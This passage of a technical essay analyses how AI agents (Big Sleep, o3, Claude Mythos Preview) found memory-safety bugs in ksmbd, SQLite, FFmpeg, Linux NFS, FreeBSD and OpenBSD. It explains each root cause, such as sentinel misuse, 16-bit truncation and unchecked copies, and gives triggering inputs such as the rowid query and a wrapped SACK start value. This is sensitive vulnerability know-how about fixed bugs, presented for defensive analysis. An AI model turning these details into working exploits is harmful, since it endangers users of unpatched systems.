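Zhang and colleagues did not test UAFX on ksmbd, so it's unclear whether it would have found the logoff bug. UAFX has no obvious way to represent a wait that lasts until a counter drops, like the one in `ksmbd_conn_wait_idle`, so it might have reported the free as dangerous even for two requests on the same connection, where the wait makes it safe. It also discards candidates that appear to involve reference counts, because these are hard to follow through a large program and would cause too many false alarms. This choice accounts for five of the eight known bugs it missed. The researchers also examined 315 use-after-free CVEs from three years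 of Linux development and found that about 23.5% involved reference counts.

o3's report on logoff depended on just this kind of detail, a count that covers the session but not the user object inside it. One good report doesn't show that o3 handles reference counts reliably. It does suggest that a model could be useful for the candidates that an analyser like UAFX throws away, provided that somebody checks what it reports.

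## The 2024 SQLite bug: a special value that one function did not expect

In October 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent found a bug in SQLite's `seriesBestIndex` function. SQLite's query-planning code numbers a table's columns from 0 upwards and uses -1 for the row identifier, which isn't an ordinary column. This -1 is a sentinel, a value with a special meaning among otherwise ordinary numbers. `seriesBestIndex` did arithmetic with it as if it were an ordinary column number, and so wrote to memory just below an array. Unlike the two ksmbd bugs, which are use-after-frees, this bug involves neither freed memory nor threads.

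### How SQLite plans a query

Programs request data from a database in a language called SQL. A query such as `SELECT name FROM customers WHERE age = 30` contains a condition, `age = 30`. Before SQLite runs the query, its query planner chooses an efficient way to find the matching rows. In most tables, each row also has an identifying number called the rowid, and a query can include a condition on it.

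Users can query SQLite's virtual tables like any other table, but functions produce their contents. One of them, `generate_series`, produces sequences of whole numbers, so `SELECT value FROM generate_series(5,50)` returns the numbers from 5 to 50. It has a visible column, `value`, and three hidden ones, `start`, `stop` and `step`. According to SQLite's documentation, the numbers in the parentheses become conditions on the hidden columns, so the query above asks for the rows where `start` is 5 and `stop` is 50.

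The planner has no built-in way to search a table that exists only as code, so it passes a list of the query's conditions to a function that belongs to the virtual table, in this case `seriesBestIndex`. That function works out which conditions it can use and estimates how much work the search will take. Each entry in the list has an `iColumn` field, which holds the number of the column that the condition applies to. The first column is 0 and the rowid is column -1, according to both the documentation and a comment next to the field in the source code.

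### From -1 to a write below the array

This is the relevant part of `seriesBestIndex`, shortened:

```c
int seriesBestIndex(...)
{
    int aIdx[7];
    ...
    for (i = 0; i < number_of_conditions; i++, pConstraint++) {
        ...
        if (pConstraint->iColumn == SERIES_COLUMN_VALUE) {
            ...
            continue;                    /* go to the next condition */
        }
        iCol = pConstraint->iColumn - SERIES_COLUMN_START;
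        assert(iCol >= 0 && iCol <= 2);
        ...
        if (/* the condition is usable and its operator is "=" */)
            aIdx[iCol] = i;              /* WRITE */
    }
    ...
}
```

The array `aIdx` has seven entries, numbered 0 to 6. The first three record where in the list the conditions on `start`, `stop` and `step` are. Since `start` is column 1, the function subtracts 1 from the column number to get the right entry:

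| Condition on | Column number | After subtracting 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `value` | 0 | | The function deals with it earlier. |
| `start` | 1 | 0 | Writes to `aIdx[0]` |
| `stop` | 2 | 1 | Writes to `aIdx[1]` |
| `step` | 3 | 2 | Writes to `aIdx[2]` |
| rowid | -1 | -2 | Writes to `aIdx[-2]`, which is outside the array |

C doesn't stop a program from using a negative position in an array. `aIdx[-2]` means the memory two entries before the start, and because each entry takes up four bytes, the write lands eight bytes too low. *SQLite3 generate_series Stack Buffer Underflow* (2024), CXSecurity's copy of Project Zero's bug report, includes AddressSanitizer's measurement of the error. The array begins at byte 32 of the memory that holds the function's local variables, and the write is at byte 24. Programmers call this a stack buffer underflow because functions keep their local variables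 in an area of memory called the stack, and the write lands before the start of the array.

The write happens only when the condition is usable and has an equals sign. A query for rowids greater than 5 also produces -2 but does not cause the write.

The compiler and its settings determine what the write damages. In Google Project Zero's tests, it replaced the lower half of `pConstraint`, the pointer that the loop uses to read the next condition, so the team considered the bug likely to be exploitable. CXSecurity rates the risk as high, but the bug report in the same entry describes the impact as limited because SQLite's command-line program includes `generate_series` by default, while the library built into other programs does not.

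### How the protection against -1 disappeared

The function used to be safe. Until August 2024, it skipped every condition on a column with a number below that of `start`. This covered both `value`, which is 0, and the rowid, which is -1. Then SQLite's *Check-in [d50b784807]* (2024) made `generate_series` more efficient for queries with conditions on `value`. ("Check-in" is SQLite's word for a commit, a recorded change to the source code.) The old test had to go, because the function now needed to look at those conditions:

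```diff
-    if( pConstraint->iColumn<SERIES_COLUMN_START ) continue;
+    if( pConstraint->iColumn==SERIES_COLUMN_VALUE ){
```

The new test catches 0 but lets -1 through to the subtraction. This mistake is easy to make because the old line did not refer to the rowid explicitly, and a programmer could reasonably have thought that it excluded only the `value` column. `seriesBestIndex` also uses -1 as a different sentinel, initially filling `aIdx` with it to mean that no condition of that kind has been found yet.

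The assertion that `iCol` lies between 0 and 2 was already in the code before the change. An assertion is a condition the programmer believes is true at that point, and a program built for testing stops if it is false. This one was correct while the old test was above it.

SQLite's *Check-in [41d58a01]* (2024), the fix of 9 October 2024, restores the test for columns below `start` and puts the newer code for `value` inside it. The faulty version had existed for just under seven weeks. In a later version of the function, SQLite's developers named the rowid's number `SERIES_COLUMN_ROWID` and handled it explicitly.

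The -1 comes from a planner function called `allocateIndexInfo`, which fills in the list of conditions. In the source code from a June 2024 commit (SQLite, 2024), this function copies the column number into `iColumn` without treating the rowid separately. It then asserts that the number is at least `XN_ROWID`, SQLite's name for -1. The planner therefore allowed -1 in this field, but after the August change, an assertion in `seriesBestIndex`, which is in a different file, required every column number that reached it to be at least 1.

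The bug's path therefore contains two functions, the one that stores -1 and the one that misuses it. A reader who has seen the comment next to `iColumn` hardly needs to read the first. `seriesBestIndex` runs about 100 lines from its beginning to the end of its loop, so this bug is much easier to explain than the ksmbd logoff bug, which involves six functions and two threads.

### A call through a table of function pointers

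The connection between the two functions is harder to find than to understand, because the planner never calls `seriesBestIndex` by name. Every virtual table has a table of function pointers, which are the addresses of the functions that implement it. For `generate_series`, the entry called `xBestIndex` holds the address of `seriesBestIndex`, and the planner calls whatever function that entry points to.

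The bug report includes the chain of calls at the moment of the bad write. `whereLoopAddVirtualOne`, a planner function, had called `vtabBestIndex`, which had called `seriesBestIndex`, for a call depth of two. But someone who builds a call graph by looking up names in the source code can't trace the chain past `vtabBestIndex`, because the next call could go to any virtual table. Searching for `seriesBestIndex` leads to the table of pointers instead of the planner. A prompt assembled by following calls, as Heelan's was for ksmbd, could easily leave out `seriesBestIndex`.

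An agent that can run the program has an easier time. If it runs a query on `generate_series`, the program follows the pointer, so the agent doesn't need to know which function the pointer refers to.

### A commit from before the bug existed

Google Project Zero chose variant analysis as Big Sleep's task because attackers keep exploiting variants of bugs that developers have already fixed, and because a fixed bug gives a model a definite theory to start from, unlike an open-ended request to find any vulnerability. The team picked SQLite because Team Atlanta had found a less serious bug there during AIxCC, an automated bug-finding competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA.

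The team collected recent SQLite commits as starting points for the agent, leaving out trivial and documentation-only changes. The agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro.

In the successful run, the seed (the commit that the agent started from) was the June 2024 commit that also shows `allocateIndexInfo`. It was made eleven weeks before the faulty code existed, and it fixed how the planner handles conditions shared by several branches of an OR. The bug that the agent found resembles the old one only in that both concern conditions on virtual tables. It is not a leftover of the old bug or the same mistake in another place. Google Project Zero calls it "only loosely related" to the seed and adds that this often happens when people do variant analysis by hand.

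The programmer Willison (2024) concluded from the announcement that language models are well suited to checking for new variants of reported vulnerabilities. That may be true, but this bug is weak evidence for it, because the seed probably helped mainly by directing the agent to the right part of a large program.

It also contained two clues. One was the line in `allocateIndexInfo` that copies the column number. The other was part of the planning function for SQLite's full-text search. That function receives the same kind of list as `seriesBestIndex` and repeatedly checks for negative column numbers. Comparing it with `seriesBestIndex` could have raised the same sort of suspicion as comparing the NTLM and Kerberos logins in ksmbd. Nothing in the published highlights suggests that the model made this comparison.

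### Before the crash: a vague theory

The model first summarised the seed commit, reasonably well in the team's opinion. It guessed that any vulnerability would most likely be in `allocateIndexInfo` or `whereLoopAddVirtualOne`, because the commit had changed how the planner uses "constraint offsets". In SQLite, a constraint is a condition, and its offset records which part of the original query it came from. The offset is stored in the same structure as `iColumn`, but it is a separate field and is unrelated to the bug.

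After several steps that Google Project Zero left out, the agent modified a test that came with the commit and ran it in the debugger. It had set a breakpoint, a place where the debugger should pause the program, but the program never reached it. The test needed a module called `tcl`, which was missing from the agent's version of SQLite.

The model identified the cause from the error message and searched the source code for a built-in virtual table to use instead. It found that `shell.c`, the file for SQLite's command-line program, registers several, including `generate_series`, `fsdir` and `completion`. It chose `generate_series` "for now as a starting point" and planned to write a query on that table that might trigger "incorrect constraint handling".

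Then the program crashed. The published excerpts from before the crash don't mention the rowid, the value -1 or `seriesBestIndex`. Google Project Zero says the model was quite vague about what it was trying to trigger, and that its test case reproduced a slightly different bug from the one it was pursuing.

The excerpts also leave out the query that caused the first crash. It must have included a condition on the rowid, since no other condition makes this assertion fail, but the excerpts don't show why the model included one. The model may have suspected that rowids were an awkward special case, which would have been a real insight, or it may have written a typical test query and been lucky. Without seeing that step, nobody outside the team can tell how much of the discovery came from reasoning about the code.

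### After the crash: a precise diagnosis

The crash message named the function and gave the line number and the condition that had failed, `iCol>=0 && iCol<=2`. The model reasoned backwards from there. To break that rule, it wrote, the query would need a condition on a column with a number greater than 3 or smaller than 1. It listed the four columns, accidentally swapping `stop` and `step`, and then remarked that a condition on the rowid has the column number -1. This led to a query designed for the purpose:

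```sql
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

The model's final report correctly explained that the query made the assertion fail because a rowid condition puts -1 into `iColumn`, which makes `iCol` -2, outside the permitted range. Neither the swapped columns nor a small gap in the reasoning affects this explanation. The gap is that 0 is also smaller than 1 but can't cause the failure, because the function handles `value` separately.

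The diagnosis was much easier than the search because the model already had the function and variable to examine, and the values the variable was supposed to have. It still had to spot the subtraction and recognize what SQLite uses -1 for. The quality of the final report is therefore weak evidence of how well the model understood the code during the search.

The published part of that report also stops at the failed assertion. The human researchers explained what happens in an ordinary build, where the program continues and writes to memory below the array.

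### The help that the agent had

The seed commit narrowed the search, and the debugger let the agent try queries and see the results. The assertion also helped because it checked the exact condition that the bug violates.

Ordinary users of SQLite don't have that check. According to SQLite's page on testing, the core of the program contains 6,754 assertions, which the normal build leaves out because they make the database run about three times slower. The team had given the agent a build with assertions switched on. In a normal build, the same query might have crashed the program in a confusing place or done no visible damage.

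The agent could also have detected the error without the assertion by using AddressSanitizer, as Project Zero did on a build without assertions. But the assertion is a better starting point for a diagnosis because it shows which rule the program broke, while AddressSanitizer reports only that the program wrote outside `aIdx` and where the write occurred.

The model also used knowledge from its training. Google Project Zero writes that this seemed to include far more about SQLite than the team knew. In some runs the model used `generate_series` straight away when it needed a test, while in others it first looked up which virtual tables there were. It can't have recalled this particular bug from training, since the faulty code was only weeks old and nobody had reported it.

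That remark about different runs shows that the team ran the agent more than once, but the team didn't publish the number of attempts, the success rate, the number of commits it tried, or the number of false positives. The bug might have turned up in every second run or once in a thousand. The bug report credits Glazunov and doesn't mention an agent, so all the public information about Big Sleep's part in the discovery comes from the team's own post.

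### Why fuzzing had missed it

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. SQLite is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, and a short, one-line query triggers this bug, so Google Project Zero asked why no fuzzer had found it first.

Existing fuzzing set-ups missed the bug mostly because they weren't testing this code. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically fuzzes the latest version of many open-source programs, used a build of SQLite without `generate_series`. A second set-up contained a version of `seriesBestIndex` from before the mistake. A third would have tested the same command-line program that the agent had, but hardly anyone seems to use that set-up. SQLite's developers also run their own fuzzer, dbsqlfuzz, around the clock, but Google Project Zero doesn't discuss it.

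The team then tried to find the bug with AFL, a widely used fuzzer that in its early years had been very good at finding bugs in SQLite. They followed SQLite's own instructions for fuzzing the command-line program. AFL alters example inputs, so they made sure the examples included the words `generate_series` and `rowid`. After 150 CPU-hours, AFL had not found the bug. Adding the words to AFL's dictionary, a list of fragments it can insert into inputs, did not solve the problem. The team concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if one of the examples was very close to the query that causes the crash.

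The reason is how AFL chooses which inputs to keep. It records which parts of the program each input reaches, and when an altered input reaches something new, AFL saves it and alters it further. In `seriesBestIndex`, a condition on the rowid runs the same lines as a condition on `stop` or `step`. Only the value of `iCol` differs, and AFL doesn't record it. AFL therefore doesn't favor a query that nearly triggers the bug over any other, and has to hit on the exact combination by chance. SQL makes this even harder because most random changes to a query make it invalid, and SQLite rejects it before planning begins.

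This is not a fair comparison between a model and a fuzzer, and the team doesn't present it as one. They admit that AFL isn't well suited to SQL. The 150 CPU-hours are also a small effort by SQLite's standards, since its developers run dbsqlfuzz continuously on about 16 cores, which adds up to 150 CPU-hours in less than ten hours. The team didn't publish how much computing Big Sleep used, so the two efforts can't be compared on that measure.

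A fuzzer that knows SQL's grammar could produce valid queries on `generate_series` and try conditions on every column, including the rowid. It would probably trigger the failed assertion before long. This bug isn't one of the "unfuzzable" vulnerabilities that Glazunov and Brand, when they introduced Naptime, hoped language models would one day find. The Big Sleep team called its results highly experimental and said that a target-specific fuzzer would probably be at least as effective at finding vulnerabilities.

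## Integer-width bugs in SQLite and FFmpeg: stored in one place, misread in another

CVE-2025-6965, the second SQLite bug linked to Big Sleep, also ends with a negative array index. In the 2024 bug, the planner stored -1 on purpose, but here the negative number is unintended. SQLite computes a correct index and stores it in a field too small to hold it, so other functions later read back the wrong number. FFmpeg's video decoder had a related bug, in which a 32-bit counter could reach the 16-bit value that meant "nothing here".

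### How a column's position turns negative

An aggregate query combines many rows into one result, such as a sum or a count. For each such query, SQLite keeps an array, `aCol`, with an entry for every column the query uses. SQLite also has an object for each mention of a column in the query, and the object's `iAgg` field holds that column's position in `aCol`.

This sketch shortens the code in Google's advisory, which CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN589* (2025), a French security bulletin, reproduces:

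```c
void findOrCreateAggInfoColumn(...)
{
    int k;
    ...
    k = addAggInfoColumn(...);          /* position of the new entry */
    ...
    pExpr->iAgg = (i16)k;               /* CUT to 16 bits */
}

int sqlite3ExprCodeTarget(...)
{
    ...
    assert( pExpr->iAgg>=0 );
    pCol = &pAggInfo->aCol[pExpr->iAgg];
    ...                                 /* READ through pCol */
}

int agginfoPersistExprCb(...)
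{
    int iAgg = pExpr->iAgg;
    assert( iAgg>=0 );
    ...
    if( iAgg<pAggInfo->nColumn
     && pAggInfo->aCol[iAgg].pCExpr==pExpr ){    /* READ */
        ...
        pAggInfo->aCol[iAgg].pCExpr = pExpr;     /* WRITE */
    }
}
```

`k` is an `int`, which normally has 32 bits and can hold values up to about 2.1 billion. `i16` is SQLite's name for a signed 16-bit number, which ranges from -32,768 to 32,767. The conversion keeps only the lower 16 bits, which for a position between 32,768 and 65,535 is the same as subtracting 65,536. Google's test query used 65,535 columns, so the last one was at position 65,534 (counting from 0), which became -2.

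The array had room for all the columns. AddressSanitizer reported a read 32 bytes before the memory block containing the array, which is where entry -2 would be if each entry is 24 bytes. A position of 65,536 would become 0, which is arguably worse for debugging because 0 passes every check for negative numbers but belongs to a different column.

### Two functions that trust the number

SQLite translates each query into instructions for a virtual machine, a simulated processor that runs them. `sqlite3ExprCodeTarget` produces some of these instructions, including the ones that fetch a column's value. If `iAgg` is -2, `pCol` points to memory before the array, and the function may copy data from there into an instruction. Another branch uses `iAgg` itself to compute where the virtual machine keeps the value. In both cases, the resulting instruction may be invalid, and the failure may not be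 visible until the virtual machine runs it.

`agginfoPersistExprCb` checks `iAgg` only against the number of columns. A value of -2 passes because it is smaller than any number of columns, so the function reads from before the start of the array. It then compares what it read with the address of the current expression and writes to the same place only if they match.

According to Google's advisory, an invalid write follows the invalid read, and the bug could let an attacker run code remotely. The published AddressSanitizer output shows only the read, though, and the write depends on a match that is unlikely to occur by accident. An attacker might be able to arrange one, but the advisory doesn't demonstrate this. Coopersmith (2025), in *SQLite: Integer truncation in findOrCreateAggInfoColumn*, presents Google's description alongside that of SQLite's developers, who mention only "a read off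 the end of an array". They also argue that someone who can run arbitrary SQL can already make a service unavailable, so a crash gives an attacker nothing new. That argument wouldn't apply to a write that an attacker controls.

Each function is reasonable given its assumption. The limit of 32,767 is well above the 2,000 columns that SQLite allows in a table by default, but a query can exceed it by using many tables at once. The two reading functions are written as if a position is never negative, which is normally true of array positions. To state the bug correctly, one has to understand `findOrCreateAggInfoColumn` and either of the readers, and know that a query can have that many columns.

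The distance between the two functions depends on how it is measured. In the build that Google tested, `agginfoPersistExprCb` is about 90 lines above the place where `findOrCreateAggInfoColumn` gets the position. Neither calls the other, but both are reached from `sqlite3Select`, which handles the whole query. AddressSanitizer's output shows `findOrCreateAggInfoColumn` ten calls below `sqlite3Select` and `agginfoPersistExprCb` 17 calls below it on a separate route. Many of these calls belong to a general routine that walks through an expression and runs a function on each piece. The routine receives that function as a pointer, so a call graph built from names would miss those calls, as it would with `seriesBestIndex`. Searching for `iAgg` would be much quicker than tracing the calls, because the code that stores the position and the code that reads it both use that name.

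The fix is in the function that stores the number. In the copy of the fix that the Linux distribution AlmaLinux applies to its SQLite package, `findOrCreateAggInfoColumn` compares the position with SQLite's limit on columns. If the position is too high, SQLite reports the error "more than %d aggregate terms", where `%d` is the limit. An assertion checks that the limit itself fits into 16 bits. With both checks, the functions that read `iAgg` can keep their assumption. MITRE's entry describes the bug as too many aggregate terms for the columns available. That description resembles the error message and doesn't mention the conversion from 32 to 16 bits, but the entry does classify the bug as a numeric truncation error.

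### Who found CVE-2025-6965?

Walker credits Big Sleep, but MITRE's entry lists Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group as the human finder and gives Big Sleep only an assisting role. Both accounts come from Google, which supplied the entry's text. The entry's field for how the bug was discovered contains only "UNKNOWN".

A Google spokesperson gave The Record a fuller account in *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Google's threat intelligence group had found traces of attackers preparing to use an unknown vulnerability, but could not immediately identify it. The group passed "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the bug. This account is consistent with both credits, since people recognized that a bug existed and then ran the agent that located it. It doesn't show whether Stolyarov found the traces, ran the agent, or worked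 out the cause from the agent's report.

The difficulty of the agent's search depended heavily on the indicators. If they showed only that the attackers' target was SQLite, the agent had to search a large program. If they included part of a query with thousands of columns, little searching remained, because the obvious next step was to check where SQLite stores the column count. Google declined to describe the indicators. It also refused to give technical details to SecurityWeek for *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, which added that there seemed to be no reports of attackers exploiting any SQLite bug in practice. The only support for Google's claim that it stopped an imminent attack is therefore its own statement.

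Joyce's remark about comparing two versions of the source code is the only public hint about what the agent read. It's hard to interpret because MITRE lists every version before 3.50.2 as affected. If that is accurate, comparing two older versions would not have shown where the bug was introduced. The agent might have compared SQLite with a modified copy, or the range in MITRE's entry might be a default.

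Google Project Zero (2024) published excerpts from the run that found the 2024 bug, but for CVE-2025-6965 Google has not published the prompt, the model's name, the code the agent opened, or any of its reasoning. The number of runs and false positives is also unknown. Google's advisory explains the bug well, but it appeared almost two months after the fix and doesn't identify which parts of the explanation came from the agent. The case is therefore a good example of how a bug can spread across functions, but it is weak evidence that a model can trace that spread.

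### FFmpeg: when 65,535 means both a slice and no slice

FFmpeg is a library for reading and writing video, and H.264 is one of the most common video formats. An H.264 decoder builds each frame from macroblocks, squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which the format groups into one or more slices. After decoding, a deblocking filter smooths the visible edges between macroblocks. The filter sometimes needs the pixels of a neighboring macroblock, but only if that neighbor is in the same slice.

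FFmpeg keeps a table that records the slice number for every position in the frame. Carlini and colleagues describe how FFmpeg fills, updates and reads the table, but name none of the functions. The following sketch is an invented simplification:

```c
uint16_t owner[POSITIONS];           /* 16-bit table */
int slice;                           /* 32-bit counter */

memset(owner, -1, sizeof owner);     /* INITIALIZE */

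owner[here] = slice;                 /* STORE */

if (owner[left] == slice)            /* COMPARE */
    use_left_neighbor();
```

`memset` fills memory one byte at a time. As a byte, -1 is eight ones in binary, so each 16-bit entry becomes sixteen ones. The entries are unsigned, so each holds 65,535 rather than -1. This is the table's sentinel for "no slice owns this position yet". The table also has padding entries for positions just outside the frame, and these keep the sentinel.

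Real videos have only a few slices per frame, but FFmpeg set no upper limit on the counter. If someone creates a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them gets the number 65,535. When the decoder processes a macroblock from that slice at the left edge of the frame, it looks up the left neighbor and finds the sentinel, which matches the current slice number. The decoder then treats the nonexistent neighbor as part of the same slice and writes to memory outside the picture.

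Unlike the position in SQLite, the slice number has not lost any information at this point, because 65,535 is the largest number that fits into an unsigned 16-bit entry. The bug occurs because that number has two meanings. Someone who looks only for numbers too big for the table would check from 65,536 upward and miss the collision at 65,535.

Each of the three steps looks safe on its own. The initialization looks safe to a reader who sees `-1` and thinks of a negative number, which no slice would have. It would be safe if the table had 32-bit entries, because the sentinel would then be far above any realistic slice number. Storing a slice number in 16 bits looks safe because frames have so few slices. The comparison works for the filter as long as no slice has the sentinel's number. To find the bug, a reader has to combine the value that `memset` produces, the type of the table's entries,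 the missing limit on the counter, and the fact that the decoder looks up positions outside the frame.

According to Carlini and colleagues, the confusion between the sentinel and a slice number dates from 2003, when FFmpeg's developers added H.264 support. It became a vulnerability only in 2010, when they reorganized the code, so the announcement calls the bug 16 years old. Carlini and colleagues don't identify the 2010 change or say what it altered. Presumably the decoder could already mistake the padding for a real neighbor, but this did not lead to a write outside the picture until the surrounding code changed. If so, a reviewer who saw only the lines that changed in 2010 might never have looked at the 2003 `memset`.

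The table resembles the old test in SQLite's `seriesBestIndex`, which implicitly excluded the rowid. In both programs, safety depended on a fact that nobody had written down next to the code that relied on it. Fuzzing was unlikely to find the bug, since a randomly altered video is very unlikely to contain 65,536 slices in one frame. As with `seriesBestIndex`, AFL's way of choosing inputs probably would not have helped either.

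The bug lets an attacker write a few bytes outside the intended memory, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be difficult to turn this into a working attack. They say Mythos Preview found the bug without human help after the first prompt. The agent could open any of FFmpeg's source files, but they don't say which file it was told to focus on or how many others it read, so people outside Anthropic can't tell how widely it had to search to connect the three steps.

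### A signed comparison in ksmbd

Two functions can also interpret a number differently without changing its integer width. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M8R2AWBV · torvalds/linux* describes such a bug, which Mythos Preview found in ksmbd's code for SMB Direct, a way of moving data directly between the memories of two computers. When a client connects, it specifies how large its messages will be. ksmbd keeps the smaller of this size and its own limit of 1,364 bytes.

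The comparison treats both numbers as signed 32-bit integers. In that type, 2,147,483,648 becomes -2,147,483,648, which is smaller than 1,364, so ksmbd keeps it. Later code reads the same 32 bits as an unsigned length, which makes the number over two billion again. ksmbd then reports to the network hardware that buffers of 1,420 bytes can hold that much. The check looks like a sensible upper limit unless one knows how the later code reads the number.

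### A Linux buffer sized for a different reply

Carlini also used Claude to find a bug in the Linux kernel's server for NFS, another file-sharing protocol. One part of the code sets the size of a buffer, and another part later produces a reply too large to fit. Unlike an integer-width bug, this one doesn't involve a number changing its value.

An NFS client may repeat its request if the reply gets lost on the network. The server saves some of its replies so that it can send one again instead of carrying out the operation twice. Each saved reply goes into a 112-byte buffer, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M3T0RBQ8 · torvalds/linux*. A comment in the source code shows that the developers arrived at this size by adding up the sizes of the parts of the reply to an OPEN request, which they described as typically the largest reply.

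A client can also ask to lock part of a file. If another client already holds a conflicting lock, the server refuses and names that lock's owner. The name can be up to 1,024 bytes long and the rest of the refusal takes 32 bytes, for a total of 1,056. `nfsd4_encode_operation` calls the function that writes the reply, measures the result, and copies it into the buffer without checking whether it fits. The longest refusal runs 944 bytes past the end of the buffer. Layton's *nfsd: fix heap overflow in NFSv4.0 LOCK replay cache*, the official description of the fix, gives the same cause.

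The comment was correct when its author wrote it, because the server did not yet support locks. The message accompanying the original change said that locking would follow "soon". The developers later added locking but left the buffer at 112 bytes. As in `seriesBestIndex` and FFmpeg, a later change broke an assumption in code that had been safe.

The bug involves two clients but doesn't depend on timing, because the first only has to be holding its lock when the second asks for one. The bug's path includes `nfsd4_encode_operation` and the function that writes the refusal. To recognize the bug, a reader also needs to know the buffer's size and the maximum length of the owner's name.

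The credit is ambiguous in much the same way as with Big Sleep. Anthropic's page says Claude discovered the bug. The page also includes the email to the kernel's developers, which says that its author found the bug "with the use of an LLM" and that he checked it and wrote the email himself. The page doesn't give the model's version, the prompt or how much code Claude read.

An article about the discovery claimed that Claude had needed to understand intricate details of NFS. In a forum thread by mtlynch, *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, a reader objected that not everything in a model's final report was necessary for finding the bug. The code partly supports this objection. Anyone who knows that the buffer has a fixed size would suspect the copy without a length check, even without knowing NFS. But showing that a reply can exceed 112 bytes requires the NFS rule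 that a refusal includes the other owner's name.

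## Finding the right function versus recognizing the flaw

CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD bug that Anthropic announced with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, resembles the Linux buffer bug. A server copies data into a fixed-size buffer without checking that the data fits, and nearly everything needed to understand the bug is in one function. The OpenBSD bug from the same announcement is also in one function, but it depends on an easily missed oddity of 32-bit arithmetic.

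Within two weeks, security companies had tried both bugs on models that anyone could use. One company reported that small, cheap models recovered much of the analysis, and another reported that even the best public models failed. The companies had given the models very different amounts of code and help.

### FreeBSD: up to 400 bytes for a 96-byte space

FreeBSD's NFS server can use RPCSEC_GSS, a method by which clients sign their requests to prove who sent them. Before checking a signature, the function `svc_rpc_gss_validate` rebuilds the request's header in memory. This sketch shortens the code in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, the original bug report:

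```c
svc_rpc_gss_validate(...)
{
    int32_t rpchdr[128 / sizeof(int32_t)];       /* 128 bytes */
    ...
    /* write eight header fields of four bytes each */
    ...
    if (oa->oa_length)
        memcpy(buf, oa->oa_base, oa->oa_length); /* COPY */
    ...
    /* check the signature */
}
```

The eight fields take up 32 of the 128 bytes, so 96 remain. The function then copies in the credential, which identifies the client and can be any length the client chooses, up to 400 bytes. That limit is enforced only in `xdr_callmsg`, a function in another file that decodes incoming requests. A credential of the maximum length therefore runs 304 bytes past the end of the buffer. The buffer is on the stack, which also holds the address where the program continues after the function ends. An attacker who overwrites that address may be able to take over the machine. The signature check happens after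 the copy, so it can't prevent the overflow.

The bug depends on two functions, because the copy would be safe if `xdr_callmsg` had a limit of 96 bytes instead of 400. But a copy without a length check looks suspicious even to someone who has never read `xdr_callmsg`. Johnston (2026, *rpcsec_gss*) fixed the bug by adding a check to `svc_rpc_gss_validate` that rejects any credential longer than 96 bytes. He made the same change in FreeBSD's version of the function for programs outside the kernel.

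The mistake dates from 2008, when FreeBSD's developers added this authentication code to the kernel. Carlini, who reported the bug, wrote that he was about 99% sure but uneasy, because it "feels like something that would have been caught". According to his report, the server must have loaded `kgssapi.ko`, a kernel module that isn't part of the standard set-up. The announcement omitted this condition when it stated that anyone could take over a machine running NFS. FreeBSD's notice is inconsistent about whether the attacker must log in, since it states that the client doesn't need to authenticate itself but then describes the attacker as "an authenticated user". Carlini's report and Johnston's description of the fix both indicate that no login is necessary.

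### OpenBSD: a number that is both too low and too high

TCP is the protocol most Internet connections use to deliver data completely and in order. The sender numbers every byte, and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. With selective acknowledgement, or SACK, the receiver can also report the start and end of each block of data that arrived after a gap, so the sender only has to resend what is missing. When OpenBSD is the sender, it keeps a list of holes, the ranges of bytes the receiver has not yet acknowledged.

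The function `tcp_sack_option` updates this list. The following sketch is based on the official patch and on the description by Carlini and colleagues:

```c
tcp_sack_option(...)
{
    /* for each block that the receiver reports: */
        if (SEQ_GT(sack.end, tp->snd_max))
            continue;               /* the end is too high: skip it */
        ...
        /* go through the holes and DELETE those the block covers */
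        ...
        if (SEQ_LT(tp->rcv_lastsack, sack.start))
            p->next = ...;          /* APPEND a hole after the last one */
}
```

If a block starts beyond the highest byte acknowledged so far, there is a new gap before it, so the function appends a hole. To do this, it writes to the last hole on the list, which `p` points to. If the function has just deleted the only hole, `p` is `NULL` and the write crashes the machine. The source code includes a comment that the last hole is `p` "(and it's not NULL)".

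The comment is correct for any sensible block. To delete the only hole, a block has to start at or before the beginning of that hole, but to add a new one, it has to start after the highest acknowledged byte. That byte is further along, so no ordinary starting number satisfies both conditions.

TCP's byte numbers have 32 bits, so after 4,294,967,295 they start again at 0, and a byte numbered 5 may come soon after one numbered 4,294,967,290. To handle this, OpenBSD decides whether `a` comes before `b` by calculating `(int)(a - b) < 0`. This works as long as the two numbers are less than 2^31 (about 2.1 billion) apart. The numbers in a real connection always are, but `tcp_sack_option` checked only the end of a block against the data OpenBSD had sent, so the start could be any number.

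Suppose that OpenBSD has sent bytes 1 to 20, and the receiver has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The only hole covers bytes 11 to 14. Now a block arrives that ends where the hole ends, which is fine, but starts at 2,147,483,665:

| Comparison | Subtraction | Result as a signed 32-bit number | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the block start at or before byte 11? | 2,147,483,665 - 11 = 2,147,483,654 | -2,147,483,642, so yes | OpenBSD deletes the hole. |
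| Is byte 20 before the start of the block? | 20 - 2,147,483,665 = -2,147,483,645 | -2,147,483,645, so yes | OpenBSD tries to append a hole. |

The second answer is the expected one. The first is wrong because a signed 32-bit number can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so the result wraps around to a negative number. Carlini and colleagues write that both subtractions overflow, but one overflow is enough. In this example, only about ten of the 4.3 billion possible start values pass both comparisons, so random testing would almost never find them.

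The fix by OpenBSD (2026) adds two tests to `tcp_sack_option`. One skips blocks that start before the oldest unacknowledged byte, and the other checks that `p` isn't `NULL` before the write. The bug's path therefore contains only that function and the one-line definition of the comparison. An earlier block must already have created a hole, but the same function does that too. As with the ksmbd login code, a reader has to imagine the function running more than once, but here they can see what the first run leaves behind without reading other code.

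### AISLE's test: the function, some context and a hint

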